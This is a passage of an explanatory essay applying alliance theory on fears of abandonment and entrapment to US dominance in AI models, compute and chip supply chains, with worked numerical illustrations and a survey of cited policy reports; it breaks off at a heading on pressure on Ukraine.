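# Allies' fears of abandonment and entrapment when their partner dominates AI

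## What are abandonment and entrapment, and why does reducing one risk raise the other?

States in an alliance promise to support one another, usually with military force, against states outside it. Members gain protection they could not provide alone, but they also become vulnerable to each other's decisions. Scholars of international relations divide that vulnerability into two risks. Abandonment happens when a partner fails to give the support a state expected, either by holding back in a crisis or by leaving the alliance. Entrapment happens when a partner pulls a state into a conflict over interests the state does not share, or shares only in part.

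In most US alliances, the United States is the patron, the stronger partner that its allies rely on for protection. Artificial intelligence (AI) adds another kind of reliance, because the United States leads in the most capable models, in the chips and data centres that train and run them (together known as compute), and in military and economic uses of AI. An ally whose armed forces and companies depend on American models could lose access to them in a dispute with Washington. Relying on them could also tie the ally more closely to US disputes with other countries. Some allied governments now pursue "sovereign AI", meaning models, compute or data under their own control. Some have also cooperated with US export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking machines to countries such as China. Either policy may reflect fear of abandonment or entrapment, but it may also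 reflect commercial ambition or a shared view of China. Telling these motives apart requires defining each fear and working out how a government that felt it would behave.

### Where the two terms come from

The standard account of the two fears is Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984). Snyder credited the pair of terms to Michael Mandelbaum's chapter on NATO in *The Nuclear Revolution* (1981). Mandelbaum starts from the fact that no higher authority protects states, so they arm themselves and look for partners. Many of these partnerships are based on convenience, and no court can make a partner keep its word once the arrangement stops suiting it.

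Abandonment comes in degrees. A partner may withhold diplomatic backing in a dispute, send less help than it promised, refuse to fight, or switch sides. Snyder sometimes used the word more narrowly, for breaking a specific treaty obligation, but the wider sense suits peacetime better. Entrapment can happen even though a sovereign state can always refuse to join a war. The state joins because it values the alliance more than it fears the losses from fighting, so the fear of losing the partner is often what makes entrapment possible.

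Snyder's later book, *Alliance Politics* (1997), builds a fuller theory from European diplomacy between 1879 and 1914, including 22 episodes of bargaining between allies. It also describes an alliance "halo", in which partners come to expect support on lesser matters that no treaty mentions and resent its absence. The defence treaties that the United States signed in the decades after 1945 contain nothing about AI models or chips, so an ally that counts on access to either is relying on the halo.

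### How support works in both directions

John Herz coined the phrase "security dilemma" in 1951 to describe how states that arm for their own safety frighten their neighbours into arming too. Snyder applied this idea about adversaries to relations between allies.

Suppose a state must decide how firmly to back its partner in a dispute with an adversary. Firm backing gives the partner less reason to look for another protector or make its own deal with the adversary, so the risk of abandonment falls. But a partner that can count on help may take a harder line than it would alone. War becomes more likely, and the state will find it difficult to stay out, so the risk of entrapment rises. The promise also deters other potential partners, which narrows the state's options.

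Weak backing has the opposite effects. A partner that doubts it will get help has good reason to be careful, and the state can restrain it by threatening to withhold support, so the risk of entrapment falls. But the same doubt gives the partner a reason to settle with the adversary, find a different protector, or offer little support when the state itself needs help. This tradeoff, in which reducing one risk tends to raise the other, is called the alliance security dilemma.

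The choice is harder because the adversary also reacts to it. Firmness may deter the adversary or provoke it, and concessions may calm it or invite further demands. Snyder drew parallels between managing an ally and managing an adversary. Supporting an ally can embolden it, much as appeasement can embolden an adversary, and a government restrains an ally by threatening to withhold force but deters an adversary by threatening to use it. The government therefore has to restrain its ally without alienating it while deterring its adversary without provoking it. It can try to do both by sending the ally a cautious message and the adversary a firm one. This mixture may work better than consistent support or consistent restraint, but it can also turn out worse than either, because diplomatic channels leak and ambiguous messages are easy to misread.

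Britain was in this position before the First World War. Its foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, understood that Britain's tightening ties with France and Russia made Germany feel encircled. According to Snyder, Grey could do little about this because conciliating Germany risked losing France and Russia. During the crisis of 1914, Grey eventually warned Germany that Britain could not stay neutral, but the warning came too late to affect German decisions. Historians still disagree about whether Britain could have prevented the war by making clear earlier that it would fight or that it would stay neutral.

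The argument that an ally's support emboldens its partner needs some adjustment when the partner is a superpower, because a small ally's support seldom changes what Washington dares to do. But an ally that hosts bases, joins operations or publicly takes a side becomes a participant, and perhaps a target, in whatever the patron starts. The trade-off therefore remains, though more because support involves the ally than because it emboldens the patron.

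### What decides which fear prevails

The balance between the fears depends first on how much each ally needs the other. Snyder separated direct dependence, the need for a partner's military help, from indirect dependence, an interest in keeping the partner out of an adversary's hands. During the Cold War, NATO's European members depended directly on the United States, which depended on them indirectly because it wanted to contain Soviet power. Before 1914, France strengthened its alliance with Russia by promising more itself, but strengthened its tie with Britain by getting a firmer promise from London. Snyder's explanation is that France was more dependent than Russia but less dependent than Britain in those relationships.

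Scholars usually conclude that weak allies worry about abandonment and strong ones about entrapment. Peh, Park and Paik (2026), in *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma*, think this overlooks how strong each fear is in absolute terms. A patron may worry more about entrapment than abandonment only because it hardly worries about abandonment. A weak ally can feel both fears more strongly than its patron feels either, because it can do little to prevent abandonment or to escape a war its patron starts. Its fear of abandonment then limits how far it can go to protect itself from such a war.

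Shared interests ease the dilemma. Two states that face the same enemy and care equally about the outcome have little reason to desert each other, and each would see the other's war as its own. But allies can agree that a country threatens them both and still disagree on how much to risk in opposing it, or on whether to bargain with it.

An explicit promise reassures the state that receives it but limits the freedom of the state that gives it. Snyder observed that a vague commitment gives a patron more bargaining power over its ally, while a firm one gives it leverage over an adversary. A patron therefore cannot get both kinds of leverage from the same wording.

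Partners also look at each other's record, though scholars dispute what they learn from it, as discussed below. The dilemma is severe when there are several great powers, as before 1914, because allies can find other partners. It is milder when there are only two, because the weaker states have almost nowhere else to go. Snyder thought this was a major reason why quarrels inside NATO persisted, since members could disagree with little risk of breaking the alliance.

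Snyder's theory treats each state as a single rational actor, leaving out domestic politics to keep the argument simple. This simplification is a bigger problem for AI than for troops, because private companies own most of the leading models and can make decisions about access without a government order.

### A worked example

A little arithmetic makes the trade-off easier to see. The example is an illustration made for this text, and its numbers measure no real alliance. An ally chooses how much support to give its patron, a number c between 0 (none) and 1 (full). Abandonment would cost it A, and entrapment would cost it E. The chance of abandonment is at its maximum, p, when the ally gives no support, and shrinks to zero as support becomes full. The chance of entrapment does the reverse, rising from zero to its maximum, q. The ally's expected loss is

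pA(1 − c)² + qEc²

The squares mean that the first bit of support does most to prevent desertion, and the last bit does most to increase the danger of entrapment. To find the best choice, set the rate of change to zero: −2pA(1 − c) + 2qEc = 0. Rearranged, this gives

c = pA / (pA + qE)

The ally should thus set its support, c, equal to abandonment's share of the total danger, pA/(pA + qE). If p = 0.3, A = 100, q = 0.2 and E = 50, then pA is 30, qE is 10, and the best c is 30/40, or 0.75. The expected loss is then 7.5, compared with 10 at full support and 30 at no support.

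| Case | Best support (c) | Remaining chance of abandonment | Remaining chance of entrapment | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.75 | 1.9% | 11.3% | 7.5 |
| p doubled to 0.6 | 0.86 | 1.2% | 14.7% | 8.6 |
| E tripled to 150 | 0.50 | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.0 |

When the patron becomes twice as likely to desert an unhelpful ally, the ally increases its support. This leaves it slightly less likely to be deserted than before, but more likely to be entrapped. When wars become more damaging, the ally reduces its support and accepts a higher risk of desertion. In both cases, its loss remains higher than it was originally, however it adjusts its support.

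The middle columns also show that the risks an ally runs don't reliably indicate which ones it fears. In the base case, the ally is six times as likely to suffer entrapment as abandonment, yet the danger of abandonment mainly drives its policy. An ally that takes large risks alongside its patron may be doing so because it fears abandonment.

The formula assumes that the ally knows the probabilities and that the patron reads its signals correctly, and mixed policies go wrong when those assumptions fail. The compromise depends on squaring (1 − c) and c. Without the squares, the ally would give full support whenever pA exceeded qE and none whenever pA was smaller. The formula also holds A and E fixed, although an ally can try to change them, for instance by building its own AI so that desertion would harm it less.

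### Does the trade-off hold?

Several scholars doubt parts of this account. Tongfi Kim's *Why Alliances Entangle but Seldom Entrap States* (2011) distinguishes entrapment from entanglement, which covers any case in which an alliance obligation draws a state into a conflict, whether or not its partner was reckless. Kim reserves "entrapment" for cases in which the partner took risks beyond what the alliance had agreed. He expects such cases to be rare because states foresee this danger and write treaties that cover only unprovoked attacks, so a partner that starts a fight cannot demand help. Kim's later work, *The Supply Side of Security*, treats alliances as contracts, in which bargaining power depends partly on how many countries can supply security.

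What counts as evidence of entrapment depends on the definition. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* uses a similarly narrow definition, under which scholars have found no case of US entrapment in war. An essay in War on the Rocks, by contrast, applies the word to US entry into a conflict that began with Israel's decision to strike. That case fits Snyder's definition if the United States did not fully share Israel's reasons for fighting, but RAND's definition would also require showing that an American commitment had emboldened Israel to strike.

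Careful treaty drafting may not keep a patron out of an ally's conflict. The Strategist's *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict* cites the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, when the United States came under pressure to act even though it had deliberately kept its commitments vague. Leaders may fight even when a treaty doesn't require it, because they think inaction would ruin their credibility.

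Escape clauses and the ability to walk away belong mostly to the partner with the bargaining power. Kim also noted, as Peh and colleagues report, that a weak ally may have little control over its partner and still suffer the consequences. Japan was in that situation in the late 1950s. It hosted American bases and feared that they would draw it into a US conflict with the Soviet Union or China, but its security treaty gave it no means of influencing American conduct. The finding that patrons are seldom entrapped is therefore little evidence of how safe their allies are, and the allies' fears are the ones that matter for AI.

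Another criticism is that support does embolden a partner, but that this may not always be bad. Benson (2013) finds, with a formal model, that an alliance may make its members more aggressive and that under some conditions this improves deterrence, because an adversary that expects a tough response may never start the fight. In the worked example, more support would then sometimes lower the chance of entrapment, so an ally could reduce both risks at once. The result depends on conditions, including what the treaty promises, so the trade-off remains in other cases. An ally also benefits less when its patron is already strong enough to deter alone, since the ally's support then adds little deterrence but still increases its exposure.

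### Loyalty and reliability

Iain Henry argues in *What Allies Want* (2020) that allies look for reliability in a patron, which he defines as agreement on how much particular interests are worth and on how to pursue them. An unreliable patron may be too timid or too aggressive. Henry rejects the assumption that allies always want their patron to stand by its other partners. Policymakers have often believed that deserting one ally makes all the rest doubt the patron's word. Jonathan Mercer, who is sceptical about reputation, replied that allies attribute a patron's welcome behaviour to circumstances and its unwelcome behaviour to character, so fighting to look loyal earns it no credit. Henry thinks both sides have mistaken what allies want.

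Suppose a patron has separate alliances with several states, and one of them provokes a war. An ally that considers the war reckless will want the patron to stay out, while another that fears the same enemy will want it to fight. If the patron fights out of loyalty to the state that provoked the war, the first ally will see it as dangerous and the second will see it as reliable.

Henry tested the idea on the First Taiwan Strait Crisis of 1954–55. The Nationalist government on Taiwan held small islands more than 100 miles away, next to the Chinese mainland, where the Communist government could shell them. American officials worried for months that giving up the islands would look like disloyalty. But archival records show that most US allies urged Washington to make the Nationalists withdraw, because they feared a wider war. Henry chose the crisis as a hard test because Washington was anxious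 about its prestige at the time, so this was where loyalty was most likely to matter to allies.

Simón (2021), in *Article Review 1063*, finds the case convincing for crises but questions how far it applies beyond them. The United States had deliberately left it unclear whether its new treaty with Taiwan covered the islands, which makes the episode an awkward test of alliance commitments. Simón also thinks the theory does little to explain how allies judge a patron's commitments to others in peacetime. Allies care about a patron's priorities as well as its reliability, so an ally may tolerate timid or reckless conduct in a distant region as long as the patron's resources remain available in the ally's own region.

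Simón's doubt about peacetime matters because decisions about chips and models mostly happen outside military crises. Henry does mean the concept to cover peacetime, but a single crisis cannot establish that it does. The core of the argument still seems sound. When Washington withholds a technology from one partner, other allies need not conclude that they are next. Whether they do depends largely on whether they share Washington's reasons and whether those reasons could one day apply to them.

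### What each fear predicts

If an ally acts on a fear of abandonment, we would expect it to make itself worth keeping by contributing more and complying with its patron's wishes beyond what its own interests would suggest. It would also ask for firmer promises and prepare for them to fail. The preparations Henry lists are larger defence budgets, stockpiles, new allies, conscription, advanced weapons and, in severe cases, nuclear arms. An ally too weak for any of this may be able only to complain or seek better terms with the adversary.

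An ally that fears entrapment can be expected to keep its distance from the patron and attach conditions to its cooperation. It would press the patron for restraint and signal that its support is unlikely. It might also limit the patron's use of bases or shared intelligence, enlist other states to help restrain the patron, or start its own peace effort. At the extreme, it would threaten to end the alliance.

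Peh and colleagues note that small states have also built up their own capabilities to distance themselves from an aggressive patron. A national army or AI model could therefore reflect either fear, so the ally's other behaviour is more informative. Self-insurance combined with close compliance suggests fear of abandonment, while combining it with refusals and limits on cooperation suggests fear of entrapment.

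Allies that feel both fears often look inconsistent. During the Gulf War of 1990–91, Japan paid towards the coalition's costs but sent no combat troops. Norway scaled back its part in NATO's 2011 operation in Libya but stayed in the coalition. Peh and colleagues find the same mixed behaviour in South Korea during three crises between the United States and North Korea (1993–94, 2002–05 and 2017–18), when it consulted closely with Washington, looked for support abroad and offered inducements to the North. They argue that observers should not mistake such wavering for weak commitment, since an ally indifferent to the alliance would not make this effort.

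Public opinion may also differ from what the theory expects of governments. In a survey of South Korean citizens for a 2025 doctoral dissertation, Leppo found that an unreliable partner lowered trust in the alliance and increased respondents' desire to loosen military integration, whereas a government afraid of abandonment might want to tighten it. The survey measured attitudes, not policy, but elected leaders who respond to an unreliable patron by complying more may have to do so against their voters' wishes.

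Compliance is the hardest sign to interpret, because an ally that agrees with its patron behaves just like one that is afraid of it. Evidence of fear has to include some sacrifice or reluctance: a policy the ally resisted, a market it gave up unwillingly, or officials who say in private that they had no choice. If fear of abandonment drives a policy, the policy should also begin or expand after the patron gives its allies a reason to doubt it. A programme that had already begun and didn't change after that probably has another cause.

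## Would a patron with a large AI lead still need its allies?

An ally has less reason to fear abandonment when its patron would suffer from losing it. The United States leads in AI, but its lead depends on Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories, Korean memory and Japanese materials, and its armed forces operate from allied territory. Some writers expect better AI to make these contributions more valuable. Others think AI will eventually replace them, leaving the patron free to decide whether to keep its allies.

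### Who supplies what

American companies develop most of the leading models and own most of the compute, but allied companies control several steps in making the chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that provide over 60% of the world's AI compute. TSMC in Taiwan prints such designs onto silicon wafers, using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly. Most of this memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. Japanese companies supply many of the materials and tools. Analysts call a supply-chain step a chokepoint when so few suppliers control it that they can deny it to others.

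The figures below on models and TSMC come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The compute figures come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a set of estimates that draws on customs records and company reports. The Japanese shares are rougher and come from closelooknet (2026), a strategy website.

| Input | Main source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models released in 2025 | United States | 50, against 30 from China, 5 from South Korea and 2 from Europe |
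| Compute, by location | United States | 72% of the total since 2022, against about 10% in China |
| Compute, by owner | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 71% at the end of 2025 |
| Fabrication of leading AI chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | Almost all |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | All |
| Blank plates for EUV masks | Japan | 91% |
| Machines that coat and develop wafers | Japan | 88% |
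| Silicon wafers | Japan | 53% |

The count of models is a loose guide to the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time. The list includes models for their citations or historical importance as well as their performance, so five Korean entries do not make South Korea a frontier developer. The compute figures are a better guide, and they leave about 18% for all countries other than the United States and China. According to RAND's summary, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) finds that Europe hosts about 5% of the world's AI compute and that its models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. The report argues that, on present trends, the European Union may have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and economic and strategic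 marginalisation.

The national shares in this table are easy to overinterpret because a company's headquarters and its operations can be in different countries. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 14 layers and records the two locations separately. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four activities, while Vietnamese companies hold one position. Neither a company's headquarters nor its local operations give a government control by themselves. A Microsoft data centre in Norway adds to Norway's compute by location and to America's by ownership, and in a dispute the ownership might matter more.

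The same caution applies to allied chokepoints. ASML builds the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, and American companies sell over 85% of chip-design software, according to closelooknet. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, places TSMC within the American sphere of influence because its factories depend on equipment from the United States and its allies. TSMC could not keep its most advanced factories running for long without American technology, though Nvidia would have very little to sell without TSMC.

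Allies also offer things outside the chip industry. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht lists data-centre sites, electricity, funding and political tolerance for construction, and notes that the United States has limited sites, turbines and political support for more data centres. Some allies host military bases. Allies also buy American AI, and much of it would have to prove useful in their factories and hospitals.

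If the United States and an ally cut each other off, the ally would feel it sooner. An American company can switch off a foreign customer's access to a model in a day. If an ally stopped supplying chips or the machines to make them, the United States would keep the chips it already owned and would notice the loss as its data centres stopped growing. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which runs a podcast on AI, Leicht argues that the imbalance would widen as frontier models became a basic input to every economy, since the United States could then cut off an ally much more easily than the ally could retaliate.

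### The case that AI makes allies dispensable

The argument that a patron could do without its allies usually begins with the idea that an AI lead compounds. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure other countries about powerful AI, notes that a small initial advantage could grow into a much larger one. In Leicht's account, capable models help engineers build better models, the revenue pays for more compute, and the additional users generate more data. A country a few months behind would fall further behind each year even if it kept improving.

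A large enough lead could then become military power, most directly by increasing the size of the patron's forces. Allies contribute soldiers, sailors and pilots, but their governments may decline to send them. A patron with autonomous drones and ships could add forces as fast as its factories could build them, and could use them without winning a vote in an allied parliament.

Some analysts describe a more abrupt change. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a US Senate subcommittee to imagine a model that could do the work of a million of the world's best programmers. One problem Mitre set out was the sudden emergence of a "wonder weapon", such as a system so good at exploiting software flaws that the first country to have it would gain a large advantage. Situational Awareness, an influential series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner,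 compares the military advantage from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with that from nuclear weapons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) attributes to this school the view that the leading superpower could eventually neutralise any adversary quickly, with little or no harm to itself. If so, an alliance against that adversary would no longer have a purpose.

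*AGI and the structural foundations of democracy and the rule-based international order* (2026) argues on economic grounds that a country with overwhelming productivity would erode other countries' comparative advantage and so have less to gain from dealing with them. A country can be better at making everything and still gain from trade. Suppose a worker in the patron's economy can make ten chips or two lenses a day, while a worker in the ally's can make one of either. The patron gives up five chips for each lens it makes, while the ally gives up only one, so both gain if the patron makes chips and buys lenses from the ally. Now suppose AI raises the patron's output of lenses to ten a day. Both countries then give up one chip per lens, so neither gains from trading one for the other.

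AI would therefore have to improve the patron's output of almost everything, including goods that depend on specialised factories, before trade stopped being worthwhile. If AI improved the patron's software production much faster than its lens production, the patron would have more reason to buy lenses abroad. Writers who expect allies to become dispensable generally assume that AI will also get good at physical production. An essay from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, gives a 99% share of world output as an example of how dominant the United States might become.

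This could begin well before such an extreme. Leicht warns that American companies may find it easier to rebuild a factory at home than to work with a foreign plant that has outdated equipment and rules against sharing its data. Investors could also buy an ally's industrial firms while they are cheap and move the know-how to the United States. AI-run research might eventually do the same to the chokepoints, by finding another way to print circuits or a replacement for a Japanese chemical.

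Allies could even become a liability if the patron's lead depends on secrecy, because a rival might steal its models from any government that has access to them. In an essay on strategy for middle powers (countries with advanced economies but no frontier AI industry), Leicht points to American policy writing that questions sharing even within the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership through which the United States already shares some of its most sensitive secrets with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

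*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could replace the present international system, in which no authority stands above states, with a hierarchy that it controls. Allies that could not leave, refuse its demands or find another protector would no longer really be allies, so abandonment and entrapment would lose their usual meaning.

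### Measuring what an ally adds

Both sides of this argument agree that AI makes the patron stronger, but they disagree about whether it adds more to what the patron can do alone or to what it can do with help. One way to measure an ally's worth is to subtract the patron's chance of success without the ally from its chance with the ally. "Success" could mean winning a war, deterring one or staying ahead of a rival in AI. The numbers below are invented.

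| Case | Chance with the ally | Chance without it | What the ally adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI lead | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| AI substitutes for the ally | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| AI complements the ally | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Decisive lead | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

AI improves the patron's chance of success in all three of the later cases. When AI substitutes for the ally, it raises that chance by 0.25 if the patron acts alone but by only 0.05 if the ally helps. This might happen if autonomous ships took over patrols that an allied navy used to run. When AI complements the ally, the gains are 0.05 alone and 0.15 together, as might happen with a targeting system that works well only with data from radars on the ally's coast. The last row shows why a decisive lead is so important to the argument, since an ally can add no more than the gap between the patron's chance alone and certainty.

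Alliances also burden the patron with troop commitments, spending and the danger of being pulled into the ally's wars. Suppose success is worth 100 to the patron and these burdens amount to 20. The alliance is then worthwhile only if the ally adds more than 0.20 to the chance of success. It does before the AI lead (a net gain of 10) and when AI complements the ally (a gain of 20), but not when AI substitutes for the ally (a loss of 10). Even at a loss, the patron might not leave. It might instead demand more money, more obedience or fewer obligations for itself, and an ally with nowhere else to go might accept. Still, the loss is a reason for p to rise in the previous section's worked example, where p is the chance that the patron deserts an unhelpful ally.

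The "without it" column doesn't distinguish between an ally that becomes neutral and one that starts supplying the patron's rival. In the substitution case, suppose the patron's chance is 0.75 if the ally is neutral but only 0.60 if the rival gets the ally's machines. If the ally would otherwise supply the rival, keeping it adds 0.25 to the patron's chance rather than 0.10, which is enough to justify keeping it. Snyder described this kind of indirect dependence.

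Allies' contributions also don't simply add up. Suppose two allies offer equally good sites for data centres and the patron needs only one. Its chance of success is 0.80 with either or both and 0.50 with neither. Together the allies add 0.30 to that chance, but each adds nothing as long as the other stays. Countries offering land and electricity usually have this problem, though a country that controls a true chokepoint does not. This gives some support to the view in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) that middle powers can together preserve a freedom of choice that none could secure alone.

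### The case that allies remain necessary

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, assumes that AGI exists or is about to and examines what it would do for the United States or China. It concludes that the country with AGI would still have to turn its technical lead into wealth, weapons or influence, and might sometimes fail. The systems would have to do particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. The paper considers five ways AGI could shift the balance of power: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and political effects. Two of these could easily weaken the first country to get AGI.

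Allies also have most to offer in converting technology into power. Leicht gives the example of an automated factory that makes robots. A frontier model proposes a better way to build a component, the factory tests it, and sensors send the results back so that the model can try again. The factory needs precise equipment and workers who can change the production line at short notice. Leicht thinks that building such a factory may be almost as hard as building the model. Germany, Italy and Japan already have much of the skilled manufacturing this would require. Forethought adds that companies that invent general-purpose technologies often capture only a small part of the value, and that most of the factories, expertise and supplier relationships that AI needs are outside the United States.

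Chipmaking is probably where a patron would find it hardest to replace its allies quickly. Farrell (2026), in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, draws on a *New Yorker* account of how EUV lithography works. Lasers hit droplets of molten tin 60,000 times a second, creating a plasma far hotter than the surface of the sun. Mirrors from the German company Zeiss collect the plasma's light, which prints the circuit. A speck of tin a nanometre wide could spoil the mirrors, so hydrogen has to blow through the chamber constantly. The process took decades to develop. AI could shorten a second attempt, perhaps by a lot, but somebody would still have to make the mirrors, assemble the machine and diagnose its faults. Farrell's larger concern is that if every government exploits its chokepoints, all of them become less secure. That would include a patron that relies on other countries' chokepoints.

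Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that the United States cannot match China's scale alone. China's large protected market gives its companies customers, and its enormous production capacity lowers their costs. No single Western market can offer the same, so American and allied companies would need to sell into one another's markets. This argument is strongest for the hardware that surrounds AI, such as sensors, networks and robots, where costs fall with volume. It applies less to the models themselves, where American companies already have the customers and the compute to stay ahead.

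A patron may also need its allies' researchers. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the latest year alone. A patron that attracts fewer foreign experts has more reason to work with them where they live. But this matters less if AI takes over a growing share of the research, as those who consider allies dispensable predict.

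A patron with a large AI lead may still need its allies' territory, because autonomous aircraft have limited range and need somewhere to take off, refuel and be repaired. Radars and undersea listening equipment also work best near what they monitor. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *The World American Alliances Were Built for No Longer Exists* counts collective deterrence and shared intelligence among the lasting military benefits of alliances. AI could increase the value of both, since it can search more recordings and images than human analysts can, provided that someone collects them. It could also reduce the need for bases if it led to cheap long-range weapons or better satellites. Neither outcome seems certain, and they may differ between regions.

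Allied consent can also make a patron's power less frightening. *Demonstrating Restraint* discusses the fear that a country with a decisive AI advantage would use it to end another country's independence, which it calls "trampling". Governments that expected this would have a strong motive to resist while they still could. A patron that discarded its allies as soon as it no longer needed them would make the fear more believable. Letting them take part in decisions would give other governments some evidence of restraint. Allied consent is most useful to a patron during the AI race, when other states can still do damage. It would be worth much less to a patron that no one could resist, so it does not by itself answer the argument that a patron with a decisive lead would no longer need its allies.

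Even overwhelming superiority might not end alliances, though. One of eight scenarios in a RAND report on how AGI might reshape the world order is called "The New '90s". As geopolitic.ro (2025) summarises it, centralised development of AGI strengthens the United States while everyone else trails behind. In the actual 1990s, the United States kept its alliances after losing its main rival, and NATO admitted new members in 1999. The comparison is encouraging for allies but imperfect, because Washington still needed their bases then and had no machines that could replace allied troops or industries.

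The best evidence that the United States needs particular allies today is that they supply technology it wants to deny China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without access to foreign memory, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028. Since most high-bandwidth memory comes from South Korea, Korean decisions about whom to supply strongly affect the American lead. The same reasoning applies to ASML's machines and TSMC's factories, although whether Taiwan's chips also protect it from attack is a separate question.

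A patron that needs to keep an ally's technology from a rival may treat the ally well or coerce it. Washington could keep South Korean memory chips out of China by defending South Korea and sharing AI with it, but it could also threaten South Korean companies with the loss of American technology. Its interest in keeping the chips from China would also fade if China learned to make enough good ones itself. For now, the United States has a reason to keep certain allies from changing sides, which is weaker than a reason to come to their aid.

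### Why the answer may change

The evidence favours the view that AI currently makes the main chip-producing allies more valuable to their patron. The argument that a patron could do without allies depends mostly on forecasts about what AI will do later, which could still come true. In Forethought's view, the United States needs its allies while it competes with China but may be able to dominate without them once it has superintelligence. On this view, an ally's worth in the illustration would rise from 0.30 to 0.40 during the race and then fall to 0.10 or less.

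Moving chip production to the United States would reduce its dependence on factories in Taiwan more than its dependence on allied companies. TSMC's American expansion began operating in 2025, and closelooknet shows the US share of leading-edge fabrication rising from nothing to between 20% and 28%. But a TSMC factory in Arizona still belongs to a Taiwanese company, buys Dutch machines and uses Japanese materials. The Netherlands may even gain, because a new factory needs new lithography machines. To do without allies altogether, the United States would have to replace every allied supplier, and failing to replace one could hold up the rest.

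The faster the United States adds compute, the more it needs allies that make chips or chipmaking machines. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. With steady growth at that rate, and ignoring chips that wear out, the latest year's sales would make up 60% of all the compute ever sold (1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6), and the following year's would be one and a half times everything sold before. Losing a year's supply would therefore severely set back a patron in a race, even if its existing chips kept working. If sales levelled off and chips lasted five years, a year's supply would be only a fifth of the compute in use.

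An ally can anticipate the decline. Suppose it expects to be worth 0.40 to its patron for three years and 0.10 afterwards. The patron may sincerely promise to share its models and defend the ally indefinitely, but after three years it will have less reason to keep that promise, and the ally will be less able to punish it for a breach. The ally's fear of abandonment could therefore grow while it is more useful than ever. The ally also has a reason to seek firm commitments early. On High Variance, an interview podcast, Leicht suggested that middle powers may have only a few years to act.

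Allies could remain useful for longer by expanding the industries AI needs. Chatham House similarly suggests that middle powers with industrial strengths specialise in one part of the supply chain until others cannot do without them. Leicht thinks countries could instead become "sufficiently useless allies" by protecting uncompetitive domestic models and shutting out American ones. He admits that no chokepoint lasts for ever, because technologies become obsolete and competitors find workarounds. But a strong position today would give an ally time and money to look for its next one.

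The American lead could also shrink. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that at most one country could win such a race and that nothing guarantees it would be the United States. In RAND's "Cold War 2" scenario, AGI development spreads to many places and strengthens America's rivals, especially China. The United States would then need allied factories, markets and bases for much the same reasons as in the first Cold War. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, consider it dangerous for Washington to race on the assumption that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. If Washington abandoned its allies on that assumption and was wrong, it would have less support against a stronger China.

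Being needed would not make an ally an equal partner. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that allies have some leverage over whether the United States includes them in a joint AI project, because it needs their resources, but that the US government would likely make the final decisions after notifying and consulting them. The allies' main alternative, a project without the United States, would be less credible for East Asian countries that rely on American protection against China.

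Being needed can also increase an ally's risk of entrapment. If AI makes an ally's bases, memory chips or lithography machines more important to the rivalry between the United States and China, the United States has more reason to insist that the ally take part, and China has more reason to treat the ally as an opponent. An ally that AI makes dispensable faces less of that pressure but has more reason to worry that its patron will leave. AI could therefore make South Korea or the Netherlands more afraid of entrapment, and an ally with no special place in the supply chain more afraid of abandonment.

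## What reasons have allies had to fear being cut off?

Even an ally that matters to the United States can lose access to American technology, because officials may restrict it over a leak, a dispute with the company that makes it, or a war they want to end. Since early 2025, US partners have lost access to intelligence, satellite images, an email account and AI models. Most of these interruptions lasted days or weeks, and few look like attempts to end an alliance. But they came with little warning, and the partners could do little to shorten them.

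### Three forms of abandonment

A patron can refuse an ally military help, such as troops, weapons or intelligence. It can cut off technology that the ally's government and companies depend on. Or it can make a deal with the ally's rival on borders, arms or trade without the ally's consent.

Allies get much more evidence about some of these dangers than others. A government may go decades without learning whether its patron would fight for it, since only a war would settle the question. Access to an AI model can stop in peacetime and come back the next month, so an ally can watch how its patron behaves and adjust. A patron can also leave its troops and technology in place but give away something the ally values more in a bargain with a rival. In Asia, American sales of AI chips to China and US talks with Beijing that touch on Taiwan have raised this worry.

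The patron's motive affects whether a cut-off is likely to happen again. A patron that withholds technology to pressure an ally will usually attach a demand and restore access once the ally gives way. If the patron is protecting the technology, the restrictions should also cover American users who pose the same risk, and should end when the problem is fixed. If a company restricts access without a government order, its competitors may not do the same. Cases often involve more than one of these motives.

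### Pressure on Ukraine and on the Criminal Court

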